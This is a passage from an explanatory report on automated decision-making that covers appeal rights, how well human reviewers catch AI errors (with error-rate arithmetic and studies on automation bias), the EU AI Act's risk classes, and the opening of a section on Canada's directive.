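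A right to contest a decision can set out exact steps or state a broad standard, and it can guarantee a procedure or a particular outcome. Article 22 of the GDPR is mostly a broad standard about procedure. American law on credit card bills is far more exact. A customer has 60 days to dispute a charge in writing, and the card company has to resolve the dispute within 90 days and can't try to collect the disputed amount in the meantime. The ban on collection is especially valuable because the company has to wait for its money if it delays. A benefits agency could similarly continue payments until it has decided an appeal. Some fraudsters would then appeal to get another month's money, so the agency might need to recover those payments later.

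The main objection is that individual appeals can't fix a systematic fault. Each appellant sees one decision, and the organisation can correct it without fixing the cause. HM Revenue & Customs had to change its Child Benefit checks as well as restore individual payments. Australia's Robodebt scheme kept raising debts by a method that tribunals had rejected in individual cases. If the allegations against UnitedHealth are true, an insurer can use successful appeals to keep its method out of court.

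This is a good argument against relying on appeals alone, but it understates what an organisation can learn from them. Suppose a fault in the agency's software affects 200 households, and 20 appeal. If the agency treats each appeal separately, it corrects at most 20 errors. If it looks for a common cause after the third successful appeal and reopens every similar case, it can correct nearly all 200, including the cases of people who never opened the letter. A law could require this. It would improve q more than a clearer appeals form would, but only for faults that produce a few successful appeals.

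Some faults never show up in a single case. If hiring software rejects qualified women twice as often as qualified men, a woman it rejects can't tell that from her own letter. Only someone with access to thousands of decisions can find it.

The agency can look for such faults by investigating suspensions that nobody appealed. Say it suspends 1,000 payments in a year, 100 recipients appeal and 25 of them rightly win. Caseworkers then examine a random 200 of the other 900 suspensions and find that 10 were wrong, which suggests about 45 wrong suspensions among the 900. If the 75 failed appeals were all correctly decided, appeals have fixed 25 errors out of about 70. q is then 0.36 and the threshold is about 0.87.

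## What human oversight adds to reliability

A check like this finds mistakes after households have lost their money. The agency could instead have a caseworker approve each suspension before it takes effect. How much safer that would be depends on how many of the software's mistakes the caseworker notices, and people often notice fewer than rules on human oversight assume.

### Forms of oversight

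People can oversee a system at different times. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) calls a person who approves each decision "in the loop" and one who watches for exceptions "on the loop". Others review decisions only afterwards, by sampling them or responding to complaints.

| Form of oversight | Suits | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Approval before each decision | Irreversible decisions that are few and can wait | Expensive, and attention fades |
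| Monitoring with power to stop | Fast systems whose harm builds up over many decisions | The person may notice too late |
| Review of samples | Large numbers of reversible decisions | Most errors fall outside the sample |
| Review on complaint | Reversible decisions whose errors are obvious to the person affected | Many people never complain |

If a caseworker needs ten minutes per file, approving the agency's 1,000 suspensions a year takes 167 hours, which is manageable. Approving all 100,000 recipients' payments even once a year would take nearly 17,000 hours, or about ten full-time caseworkers.

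A bank that screens card payments has less than a second for each one, so staff can't approve them individually, but they can watch the totals. If the benefits agency normally suspends four payments a day and one morning the software suspends 400, a caseworker can switch it off before the afternoon. Monitoring totals works well against a fault that repeats across many cases, but it does little about a single mistake that happens too quickly for anyone to step in. Drivers who must take over from a car's automation at short notice also have little time to step in.

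*Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) treats monitoring as a signal detection task, in which overseers gather cues until they have enough evidence to intervene. They need access to the cues, the ability to notice them and enough knowledge to interpret them. A caseworker whose screen shows only a fraud score has almost no evidence for deciding whether to intervene, however conscientious they are.

No form of oversight works well for decisions that are both fast and irreversible. It is usually better to slow such decisions down or make them reversible. For example, if software deletes old case files, a 30-day delay before each deletion gives staff time to find mistakes.

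Reviewing a sample of cases is mainly useful for estimating how often the system is wrong. It does little for most of the people affected. If reviewers check 5% of cases and catch 40% of the errors in them, they correct only 2% of all errors.

### The combined error rate

Suppose a system errs in 5% of cases, and reviewers catch 40% of the errors but wrongly overturn 1% of correct outputs. In 10,000 cases, the system makes 500 errors. The reviewers correct 200 and miss 300, but they also turn 95 of the 9,500 correct outputs into errors. That leaves 395 errors, or 3.95% of cases.

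If e is the system's error rate, c is the share of errors that reviewers catch and w is the share of correct outputs that they wrongly overturn, the combined error rate is

e × (1 − c) + (1 − e) × w

The reviewers in this example catch two-fifths of the errors, but the review removes only about a fifth of them. Other reviewers could do much better or make things worse.

| Reviewers | Errors caught (c) | Correct outputs overturned (w) | Combined error rate |
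|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% | 5% |
| As in the example | 40% | 1% | 3.95% |
| Rushed, and approve nearly everything | 10% | 0.5% | 4.98% |
| Skilled, with enough time | 80% | 0.5% | 1.48% |
| Suspicious but poorly informed | 60% | 5% | 6.75% |

Suppose a system errs in a fraction e of cases, and reviewers correct a fraction c of its errors but overturn a fraction w of its correct outputs. Review then reduces the number of errors only if c/w is greater than (1 − e)/e. For a system that errs in 5% of cases, (1 − e)/e is 19, so reviewers who overturn 1% of correct outputs must correct more than 19% of the errors.

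This becomes harder as the system improves. If its error rate falls to 1%, the ratio has to exceed 99, and the reviewers in the example would raise the error rate to 1.59%. But if they see only doubtful cases, and the system gets 20% of those wrong, they would lower the error rate in those cases to 12.8%, removing more than a third of the errors. An agency with limited staff should usually send reviewers the doubtful cases instead of spreading their attention evenly across all cases.

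Reviewers also need to be independent of the system. Suppose half of the software's errors come from an outdated address record, and caseworkers consult the same record. If they catch none of those errors and 40% of the others, the combined error rate is 4.95%, so the review barely lowers the error rate.

Adding a second reviewer lowers the error rate only slightly, from 3.95% to 3.69%, if the two work independently and either can overturn an output. Together they catch 64% of the errors but wrongly overturn nearly 2% of correct outputs. If the second reviewer always agrees with the first, the error rate doesn't change, and the agency pays for two reviews.

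The benefits agency also has to weigh errors by the harm they do. A wrongful suspension counts as 9 and a released fraudulent payment as 1. The agency's software, set at 0.9, suspends 930 fraudulent payments and 70 legitimate ones. Caseworkers who catch 40% of the wrongful suspensions prevent 28 of them, which reduces the harm by 252. Even if they also released 10% of the fraudulent payments, that would add back only 93. Review can therefore reduce the total harm of a harsh decision even when the reviewers are wrong more often than the software.

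All of this depends on c and w, so an agency needs to know how well people review a system's advice in practice.

### People who follow wrong advice

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a system's output despite evidence against it. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust. Twelve of the other 40 were wrong.

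| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The last column is roughly the catch rate, c. Experience more than doubled it, but even the experts missed over half of the errors. The system was simulated and wrong unusually often, so the exact figures may not apply to a real clinic.

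Training does not remove the problem either. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 randomised trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan who had all taken a 20-hour course that covered how to evaluate AI output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT's answers. For half of the doctors, the researchers deliberately put errors into three of the six answers. These doctors scored 73.3% on diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for the others.

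Doctors in the trial could choose whether to consult ChatGPT, and NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that about 70% did. The trial had no group without AI, so it shows the harm from wrong advice but not whether doctors would have done better with no advice.

The EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to enable overseers to "remain aware" of automation bias, which is the only psychological bias the law names, according to *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025). The results above suggest that awareness may not be enough. The doctors in Pakistan, for example, had been taught to be critical and still did worse when the advice was wrong.

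Oversight also depends on how much effort it takes to correct the AI. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites an experiment in which 2,784 people checked AI suggestions while labelling data and were less likely to correct wrong ones when doing so took extra work. If an agency lets caseworkers approve a suspension with one click but requires a written justification to reject it, it should expect them to approve a lot of suspensions.

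Vigilance can also fade quickly. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), people supervised an AI agent whose work sometimes contained a hidden defect. When the agent had just failed visibly, participants fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects in the next task. When one correct task came between the visible failure and the hidden defect, they fixed 1 of 11. The samples are small, but the result suggests that reviewers may be least careful after a run of good work, which is most of the time with a reliable system.

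Better presentation may not be enough to make human oversight more reliable. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) tested an interface that spelled out a task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Participants found errors faster and felt more confident, but were not meaningfully more accurate.

### People who reject good advice

Reviewers can also be too sceptical. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared 1,592 members of the American public with cadets at West Point, the US military academy. The public followed incorrect advice in 9.0% of trials and the cadets in 3.9%, but both groups rejected correct advice more often than they followed incorrect advice.

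Some people override a system to suit their own preferences. In *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues asked 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany to choose between pairs of applicants for a job or a loan. Some worked alone, while others had advice from either a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality or a "generic" one that favoured men and Germans. The researchers told those with advice which AI they had.

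The professionals followed the two systems equally often. The generic system shifted their choices against women and Italians, so human oversight did not prevent the discrimination. But even when the AI clearly favored one applicant, the professionals picked that applicant only about 55% of the time, and most would have earned more in the experiment by following either system throughout. In interviews afterwards, they put their company's interests ahead of their own view of fairness and asked for clearer guidance on when to override.

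In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang studied real bail decisions in an American city where judges could overrule an algorithm's advice on whether to release defendants before trial. According to NBER's *Algorithms, Judicial Discretion, and Pretrial Decisions* (2024), the judges rejected 12% of recommendations to release low-risk defendants and 54% of recommendations to detain high-risk ones. On average, the misconduct rate among the defendants a judge released was 2.4 percentage points higher than the researchers estimated it would have been if the algorithm had released the same share of defendants.

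About 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overruled it, and most of their overrides were no better than random. These judges were also more easily swayed by unrelated events. After they heard a case in which a defendant had been arrested for a serious violent crime while on release, their release rate for other defendants fell by up to about 12 percentage points.

*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (2024) reports another trial, which suggests the opposite. It randomly varied whether a judge saw an algorithm's risk assessment. The assessment did not make the judge's decisions on cash bail more accurate, but replacing the judge with the algorithm would have made them less accurate. The two studies measured accuracy differently and in different courts, so an agency can't assume from either that its own staff will be better or worse than its software. Dyevre (2026),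 in *Man and Machine*, reviewed the wider research and concluded that AI aids have so far had "at most modest effects" on pretrial and sentencing decisions.

### Where review helped

A software fault in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, created a natural test of human review. The county uses a program that scores calls about possible child abuse or neglect from 1 to 20, and call workers decide which to investigate. For a time, the program miscalculated some of its inputs and displayed the wrong score. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) analysed 11,802 referrals from before and after the program's introduction.

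Among cases displayed with a score of 11 to 15, call workers investigated almost 60% of those whose true score was higher, compared with around 30% of the rest. Social workers later opened a case for more than half of the families with underestimated scores, compared with 15% of the others. So the call workers were noticing real risks that the displayed score had missed.

Workers were less good at spotting scores that were too high. The program flagged the most serious cases for investigation, which was mandatory unless a supervisor agreed otherwise. Workers investigated 66% of the flagged cases, and still investigated 57% of those that should not have been flagged.

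De-Arteaga and colleagues suggested that the workers succeeded because they had heard the call, could look up the original records, and had learned to make these decisions before the program existed. The study was retrospective and could not test these explanations separately. If learning without the program was important, the county's advantage may shrink as it hires people who have always worked with the score.

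The 10% of bail judges who outperformed the algorithm also had information it lacked, and they paid more attention to matters such as substance abuse and whether the defendant could afford bail. In a randomised trial described in *A large language model for complex cardiology care*, general cardiologists worked with an AI model that made clinically significant false statements in 6.5% of its answers. They usually noticed these, and assessments by doctor and model together contained fewer errors overall. The 6.5% comes from the cardiologists' own reports, though, so it may leave out false statements they missed.

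These successes are not typical. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (2024), which pooled many experiments, found that people and AI together did worse on average than the better of the two alone. Combining them may still be worthwhile, since an organisation may not know in advance which is better, and the answer can vary from case to case. But the finding is a good reason not to assume that a person and a program will correct each other's mistakes.

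### Green's argument against oversight requirements

Ben Green, of the University of Michigan, argues that requiring human oversight can do more harm than good. Green (2021), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, surveyed 41 laws, proposals and guidance documents. Twenty restricted decisions made "solely" by automated means, 14 emphasised that officials must keep their discretion, and seven called for "meaningful" human input. The argument runs roughly as follows:

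1. These policies allow governments to use algorithms in important decisions on condition that a person oversees them.
2. People can't reliably do what the policies ask. They accept wrong outputs and reject right ones, and neither explanations nor training has solved this.
3. The faults that made oversight seem necessary therefore remain.
4. Politicians and the public nonetheless feel reassured, so agencies adopt systems that they should have improved or rejected.
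5. When something goes wrong, the blame falls on the official who used the system, while the leaders who bought it and the company that sold it escape.

On the second premise, Green adds that governments often adopt an algorithm because it predicts better than their staff, and then ask the same staff to check its predictions. Judging whether a prediction is good can be harder than making one.

For the fourth, Green cites *State v. Loomis* (2016), in which the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consider COMPAS scores when sentencing. The court worried about errors and bias, so it required written warnings and said the scores could inform a sentence but not determine it. It upheld Loomis's own sentence partly because the judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green objects that a score is useless if it never changes a sentence, and that all the court's worries apply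 again if it does.

The fifth premise is based on cases such as a wrongful arrest in Detroit that followed a false facial recognition match. The police chief blamed the detectives' "sloppy" work. But the chief also admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time, and the detectives had not chosen to buy it.

The second premise is too strong if it means that people never catch errors, because they caught some in Allegheny County. It is still a sensible starting assumption, and most of the newer experiments support it. The fourth premise is harder to prove, because nobody knows what legislators would have done if they couldn't require oversight. Some might have banned the systems, and others might have allowed them with no safeguard. The fifth describes a real temptation for managers, though a law could reduce it by holding them accountable for the choice of system.

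Green does not want to remove people from decisions, but would require an agency to first justify using an algorithm at all, by showing that it is trustworthy and that the decision does not depend too heavily on individual judgement. Green would ban some uses outright. If the agency plans to rely on human oversight, it would also have to show by experiment that people can provide it, testing first with members of the public and then with the officials who will use the system. The agency could proceed only if the public or an elected body approved its written case, and it would have to keep monitoring how staff used the system.

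A practical objection is that people may behave differently in an experiment. De-Arteaga and colleagues warned that call workers might treat an invented report of child abuse less seriously than a real one, which is a reason to test reviewers at work as well as in a laboratory. Green's process would also be slow. But agencies rarely have to show that their existing procedures work, which is a reason to measure those procedures by the same standard.

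### Accountability and a hearing

Human oversight has purposes besides catching errors. *Better Together*, an article on the AI Act, connects oversight with a view of fairness that includes accountability and empathy. Someone about to lose their income may want to explain themselves to a person who can understand what the loss means to them, and to know who is responsible for the decision. Green also accepts that some decisions call for individual judgement that fixed rules can't provide. On this view, a society could reasonably keep human decision-makers even if they made slightly more mistakes.

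This is a strong reply where it applies, but many forms of oversight provide neither benefit. A caseworker who approves 60 suspensions an hour without contacting anyone gives nobody a hearing. *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance* (2026) discusses a benefits tool called Avola, which is defended in a public register of algorithms on the grounds that caseworkers have the final say. The paper calls this a "shaky reassurance", since caseworkers may feel compelled to accept results that seem objective.

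An agency that keeps a person in the process to give recipients a hearing should make sure they can speak to that person, who needs the time to listen and the authority to change the result. The director should remain accountable for choosing the software. A hearing may lead to corrections, but the right to be heard does not by itself make the software more reliable.

### Evidence before a lower tier

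Rules that cover only "solely" automated decisions in effect put a system in a lower tier as soon as a person approves its output. The AI Act's exemption for preparatory tasks can have a similar effect. Moving down a tier implies that the risk is much smaller, but the reviewers in the earlier example removed only a fifth of the errors. Even if they had caught every error, the combined error rate would still have been 0.95% because they overturned some correct outputs.

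Human review should lower a system's tier only if there is evidence that the reviewers catch errors. The agency can collect this evidence by adding test files with known answers to the caseworkers' normal queue, including some wrongful suspensions, and removing them before they affect a real household. Airports similarly add images of fake weapons to X-rays of passengers' bags. The test files show how many errors the caseworkers catch and how many correct suspensions they overturn.

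The agency needs a fair number of files with planted errors. If caseworkers catch 8 of 20 errors, their true catch rate could be from about 19% to 64%, and at 19% the reviewers in the example would do no good. Catching 40 of 100 narrows the range to about 30% to 50%. The planted errors should also include the kinds that do the most harm. If caseworkers spot every misspelt name but never question a false record of emigration, their review does not justify a lower tier for the system.

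The same test would suit people who click through an AI agent's approval prompts. In either setting, the result holds only while working conditions stay similar. If the agency doubles the number of files each caseworker reviews in a day, it should treat the software as unsupervised until it has retested the caseworkers.

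## The EU AI Act: classes based on intended use

A system's class under the EU's AI Act depends mainly on what the system is for, so a company can often work out the class before anyone has measured the system's error rate or tested the people who review it. Under the Act, the provider is the organisation that develops a system and offers it under its own name, and the deployer is the organisation that uses it. The benefits agency would be a deployer and its supplier a provider. Most of the duties fall on providers.

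### The classes and their dates

| Class | Examples | Main duties | Start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Social scoring, manipulation through subliminal techniques | Nobody may sell or use the system | February 2025 |
| High-risk | Software that ranks job applicants, AI in many medical devices | Risk management, testing, documentation, human oversight | December 2027 or August 2028 |
| Transparency duties | Chatbots, image generators | Tell people they are dealing with AI, mark synthetic content | August 2026 |
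| Everything else | Spam filters | Almost none | – |

The classes can overlap. A chatbot that interviews job applicants is high-risk, and its provider must also make sure applicants know they are talking to a machine.

General-purpose models have a separate tier. Their providers must document them and face stricter duties if a model poses "systemic risk", which the Act presumes when training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. The Act's best-known number therefore measures the computing used to train a model, not how often the model is wrong. A system built on a general-purpose model is still classified by its intended use.

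The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), dated 8 July and in force since 27 July, postponed the high-risk rules from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for a list of sensitive uses, and from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The stated reason was that technical standards and national authorities were not ready. IAPP's *European Commission delivers draft high-risk AI guidelines after delays* adds that more than 110 EU-based businesses had lobbied for a two-year pause.

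Systems already on the market when the rules start are exempt until their design changes significantly. If one unit was sold before then, later units of the same model are also exempt. This gives a provider a reason to leave an old design alone, even if a redesign would make it safer. For systems used by public authorities, the exemption is temporary. If the benefits agency installs its software in 2027, the agency and its supplier must comply by 2 August 2030, even if the design hasn't changed.

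### The product route

*Article 6*, in the amended text on artificialintelligenceact.eu, sets out two ways for an AI system to be classed as high-risk. The first applies to AI that is itself a regulated product or a safety component of one. The product must fall under one of the laws listed in Annex I, which cover products such as lifts, toys and medical devices, and those laws must require an outside body to assess it before sale. Software that looks for tumours in scans will usually qualify.

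This route uses product law to judge the stakes. That is reasonable for lifts and pacemakers, since regulators have long experience with how they injure people. But an outside assessment is only a rough sign of danger, because product laws also require it for other reasons. The 2026 amendment corrected one such case, so a product that needs an assessment only because it might cause harmless radio interference no longer brings its AI into the high-risk class.

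The amendment also narrowed the meaning of "safety component". AI that serves only convenience, efficiency or similar purposes unrelated to safety no longer counts, unless its failure would endanger health and safety. For example, software that predicts which floor people want, to shorten the wait for a lift, would count only if a fault could do more than lengthen the wait, such as open the doors between floors. This is one of the few places in Article 6 where a system's class depends directly on what happens when it fails.

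Industrial machinery has moved to the part of Annex I for products that the Act governs only indirectly, such as cars and aircraft. The Commission must add equivalent AI requirements to the machinery rules, which must apply by August 2028.

### The listed uses

The other route is Annex III, a list of uses in eight areas. Arthur Cox's *EU AI Act Commission draft guidelines high-risk AI systems* names the areas as biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration and border control, and justice and democratic practices.

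The entry on public benefits covers systems that evaluate eligibility and systems that grant, reduce, revoke or reclaim benefits. The agency's software is therefore high-risk whether it suspends one payment for a week or closes the case and reclaims three years of benefits.

Article 6(3) exempts a listed system that poses no significant risk of harm, for instance because it does not materially influence the decision. A provider can rely on any of four conditions, which the Act's recitals illustrate:

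- The system performs a narrow procedural task, such as sorting incoming documents by type.
- It improves the result of work that a person has already finished, such as the wording of a letter.
- It looks for patterns in past decisions or departures from them, such as a teacher's unusual marks, and does not replace or influence the earlier human assessment without proper human review.
- It prepares for an assessment, for example by indexing or translating documents.

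These conditions cover the system's task but not the harm an error could cause, which is a weakness because a preparatory task can decide the outcome. Suppose software translates an asylum seeker's statement and turns "they will kill me" into "they will fire me". The official who reads the translation makes the decision but has no way to notice the mistake. The provider could argue that translation is only preparatory, yet the error might lead to a deportation that nobody can fully undo.

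A listed system that profiles people is always high-risk, even if it would otherwise be exempt, which closes part of this gap. Profiling means automatically processing personal data to evaluate things like people's work performance, health, finances or behaviour. The agency's software estimates how likely each recipient is to be committing fraud, so its supplier cannot avoid the high-risk class by arguing that caseworkers make the final decision. The translation software doesn't evaluate people, so this rule would not apply to it.

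The profiling rule can also be too strict. A recruitment system that only predicted which applicants would prefer a morning interview might count as profiling, and therefore as high-risk, even though its worst mistake would be an interview at an inconvenient time.

### Where reversibility enters

Reversibility does not appear in either route. It appears in Article 7, which governs how the Commission may change the list of uses. The Commission can add a use only in one of the eight existing areas, and only if the risk is at least as great as the risk from uses already there. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 7* sets out eleven criteria for judging this. They include:

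- how severe the harm could be and how many people it could affect
- whether people can opt out, and how much weaker they are than the deployer
- whether a person can override the system
- whether its outcome is "easily corrigible or reversible"
- how large and how likely its benefits are
- whether EU law already provides effective redress, leaving aside claims for damages

This list covers most of what should determine a deployment threshold, but the criteria guide the Commission when it revises Annex III. Nobody has to apply them to each system, and a provider cannot use them to argue that its own listed system deserves a lower class.

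Reversibility has little effect even when the Commission decides whether to add a use to the high-risk list. Article 7 states that outcomes with an adverse impact on health, safety or fundamental rights "shall not be considered to be easily corrigible or reversible". The Commission can add a use only because of those same harms, so a use can hardly ever be judged less risky because its harm is easy to undo. If a wrongly suspended benefit counts as an adverse impact on a fundamental right, Article 7 treats it the same way whether the agency restores it within hours or the family loses its home.

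This rule has some merit because officials tend to overestimate how much they can put right, as the US Supreme Court arguably did when it relied on back payment in *Mathews v. Eldridge*. Excluding damages claims makes sense for a similar reason, since money often arrives late and may not restore what a person lost. But an organisation gains nothing under Article 7 by making its errors quick to correct. The Commission would consider a use no more reversible if its deployers corrected nearly all their mistakes within a week than if they took a year.

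Some duties for high-risk systems do involve reversal. Under Article 14, the people who oversee a system must be able to override or reverse its output. But cancelling a suspension does not help a recipient who has already been evicted.

### What high-risk status requires

The Act sets no numerical error rate for high-risk systems. Article 15 requires "an appropriate level of accuracy" that stays consistent throughout a system's life, and providers must state in the instructions the level and the measure they used. A recital reproduced in Hannes Snellman's *CHAPTER III* says that the stakes are particularly high in health care and that diagnostic systems should be "reliable and accurate", but it gives no figure either.

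Article 9 comes closer to setting a threshold. A provider must identify the foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, reduce them, and judge whether the remaining risk is acceptable. The provider must also test the system against metrics and "probabilistic thresholds" that are defined in advance and suit the intended purpose. So every high-risk system should have a threshold of some kind, but the provider chooses it.

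Legislators had good reasons not to set a numerical threshold. A 1% error rate might be excellent for software that ranks job applicants and terrible for a safety component in a lift. A single figure would also not distinguish false positives from false negatives.

A supplier might choose a measure that makes its system look good. It could state the 99.0% accuracy from the earlier example, and the agency would learn only later that 400 entitled people had lost their payments. The agency should ask for separate rates of wrongful suspensions and missed fraud, and for the number of cases behind each.

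Article 14 requires human oversight in proportion to the risks, the system's autonomy and the context. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, stay alert to automation bias, ignore the system's output and stop the system. Deployers must choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority. For remote biometric identification, which recognises people at a distance, two people must normally confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it. The Act exempts some police, border and asylum work from this rule, although a false match there can be especially harmful.

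None of these provisions requires a deployer to measure how many errors its overseers catch. An agency could appoint trained caseworkers, give them a stop button and still not know whether they catch one wrongful suspension in ten or nine in ten.

The Act gives some people affected by a listed system the right to an explanation of the system's role in a decision. This right supplements the GDPR's right to contest certain automated decisions.

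### Intended purpose and the draft guidelines

A system's class depends on its intended purpose, which is the use its provider describes in instructions, advertising, sales material and technical documents. The Commission was supposed to publish classification guidelines for providers by 2 February 2026, but it published a draft on 19 May. Secure Privacy, a company that sells compliance software, reports in *EU AI Act High-Risk Classification 2026* that the final version is due by the end of the year. The Commission had apparently not adopted it by early December. The guidelines will not be binding, since only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

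General-purpose systems are the hardest to classify because they have no single purpose. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) treats a system as high-risk if its provider presents it as suitable for a broad range of work and does not consistently exclude high-risk uses, especially where such uses are feasible and foreseeable. Forbidding these uses in the terms of service is not enough if the advertising encourages them.

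For example, a provider might sell an assistant "for every job in your office", with a video of a manager using it to choose between applicants. The assistant would be high-risk even if the small print excluded that use. This is sensible, because otherwise any provider could avoid the high-risk class by adding a one-sentence disclaimer.

A provider can still avoid the duties for high-risk systems by repeating the exclusion in all of its material, and many probably will. Responsibility may then pass to the customer, because a deployer that changes a system's intended purpose so that it becomes high-risk takes on the provider's duties. A café owner who asks a general-purpose AI assistant to rank 50 applications for a waiter's job could arguably fall under this rule. The owner is unlikely to know that, and could not produce the technical documentation even if they did.

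Legislators went beyond intended use for one kind of harm. Since 2 December 2026, the Act has prohibited systems that make realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material. The ban on selling them covers systems intended for this and, regardless of the provider's stated purpose, systems that foreseeably and repeatably produce such material without reasonable safeguards. Extending this approach to all high-risk uses would protect more people, but providers of general-purpose systems would have to guard against every sensitive use a customer might think of.

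The draft guidelines also address human involvement and agentic systems, according to Management Solutions' *Draft guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems*. Under Article 6 itself, human approval does not take a listed system out of the high-risk class. To remove it, the provider must show that one of the four conditions applies and that the system does no profiling. This is stricter than rules limited to "solely" automated decisions, and the evidence on how often reviewers miss errors supports the stricter approach.

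AI agents fit the scheme less well because one agent can do tasks that belong in different classes. The provider describes the agent's purpose before selling it, but the user decides what it does with each new instruction. The same agent might book a meeting room and then reject 30 job applicants, and only the second task is a listed use.

### How many systems are high-risk

In 2021, the Commission estimated that 5% to 15% of AI applications would be high-risk. appliedAI (2023), a German initiative that promotes the use of AI, tested this estimate in *Risk Classification of AI Systems from a Practical Perspective* by classifying 106 systems used in companies. It found that 18% were high-risk, 42% were low-risk and 40% were unclear, so the true share of high-risk systems could have been anywhere from 18% to 58%. The unclear cases were mainly in critical infrastructure, employment and law enforcement.

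That study used drafts of the Act. appliedAI Institute for Europe's *Risk Classification Database* notes that the classifications did not account for the Article 6(3) exemptions and that the systems came mainly from industry, with a bias towards Germany. The 40% figure is good evidence that the drafts were confusing, but weaker evidence about the final law.

In 2026, appliedAI Institute for Europe's *Risky Business or Safe Bets?* reported a larger test, which examined 628 German AI startups and classified 559 of them. It put 25.4% in the high-risk class, 26.3% in the transparency class and 48.3% in the low-risk class, and found no prohibited systems. The institute concluded that the Commission's estimate does not hold for German AI startups.

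The comparison is not quite fair, because the Commission estimated the share of applications and the institute counted companies. The institute classed each startup by its riskiest product, but the 628 startups had 2,451 uses in total. If each of the 142 high-risk startups had only one high-risk use, about 6% of all uses would be high-risk, which is within the Commission's range. The real share is probably higher, since some startups will have several high-risk uses. The study again left out the Article 6(3) exemptions, which could lower the share.

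Five language models voted on the risk class of each use, and two human reviewers then checked the result. The models put 197 startups in the high-risk class. The reviewers moved 55 of them to a lower class and moved no startups to a higher class. The models may have missed no high-risk startups, or the reviewers, who saw the models' answers first, may have accepted some "low-risk" labels too readily.

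The 69 unclassified startups are about 11% of the total. Some had published too little information to be classified, while others sold products whose class depends on the customer. For instance, shift-planning software might be low-risk if it uses only predicted customer numbers and high-risk if it uses the characteristics of individual employees.

Companies also find the rules hard to apply to their own systems. In *Self-Service or Not?* (Schnitzer, Hoeving and Zillner, 2026), 78 employees of a very large company classified AI systems using an online questionnaire that followed the Act. The employees struggled with legal definitions and with whether the Act applied, though clear explanations and worked examples helped. The Commission's guidelines should therefore be useful because they contain many examples, even though they are not binding.

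### Objections to the Act's classes

The most obvious objection to a fixed list is that it will leave out some harmful uses. The entry on credit scoring, for example, excludes software that detects financial fraud. A bank that wrongly freezes an account can leave a family unable to pay its rent, just as the benefits agency can, but only the agency's software is on the list. The Commission reviews the list every year, which is slow for a family whose account is already frozen. It can add uses without a new law, but only within the eight areas.

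Self-assessment is a more serious weakness. Providers decide whether their own systems are high-risk, and that classification is expensive. The appliedAI Institute cites a 2021 estimate of €216,000 to €319,000 in the first year for a company with 50 employees and one product. Suppose compliance costs €300,000 and a provider expects a €3 million fine if an authority discovers deliberate misclassification. If the provider cares only about money, it will misclassify the system whenever the chance of discovery is below 10%.

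A provider that relies on an Article 6(3) exemption must at least document its reasoning and enter the system in an EU database. The 2026 amendment weakened this check by removing the summary of the provider's reasons from the database entry. National authorities can still request the full assessment, but journalists and affected people can no longer read even a summary. The European Parliament and Council described the shorter entry as more proportionate, but it saves a provider perhaps an hour's work, since the provider must write the assessment anyway. That saving doesn't seem to justify the loss of public scrutiny.

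Critics can also object that the Act gives too little weight to benefits. Benefits are among the criteria for changing the list, but a provider cannot get a lower class by showing that its system makes fewer mistakes than the people it would replace. If compliance delays a good cancer detector by a year, some patients will be diagnosed late. This objection would be very strong against a ban, but it is weaker against the high-risk class, because providers may sell high-risk systems once they meet the requirements. A company that can't show its cancer detector is accurate also hasn't really shown that it benefits patients. The objection is strongest for small companies with useful products, which may give up on launching if they have to spend €300,000.

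Fixed classes have the advantage of being predictable. A startup can find out before it writes any code that software for ranking applicants will be high-risk, and can budget for that. Two suppliers of similar products have the same duties, and an authority can check a class without deciding how bad each error is. Calculating the harm from errors separately for every system would be more precise, but the people who wanted to use the system would often supply the figures. The agency's director, for example, could lower the threshold by deciding that wrongful suspensions did less harm, but that decision would not change the software's high-risk class under the Act.

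This argument is strong where the class is clear, as it is for the benefits agency. It is much weaker for the shift-planning company, which has to pay for legal advice and may still get the class wrong. Even a clear class settles only which duties apply. The agency's supplier knows that its software is high-risk, but it must still decide how many wrongful suspensions are acceptable. The director asked how often the software must be right, and the Act does not set a number.

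## Government rules for automated decisions: Canada's scores and other tests

Canada's federal government scores each system on its risk, not its accuracy. Officials fill in a questionnaire about a planned system and add up the points. The total puts the system at one of four impact levels, which determines its safeguards.

Canada's rules are in the Directive on Automated Decision-Making, a 2019 directive from the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat, which sets management rules for federal departments. The Secretariat last updated it in June 2025. Departments had until 24 June 2026 to make older systems comply, according to *Responsible AI in the Canadian Public Sector*, a guide from Button, a company that builds digital services for governments.

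### Which decisions the directive covers

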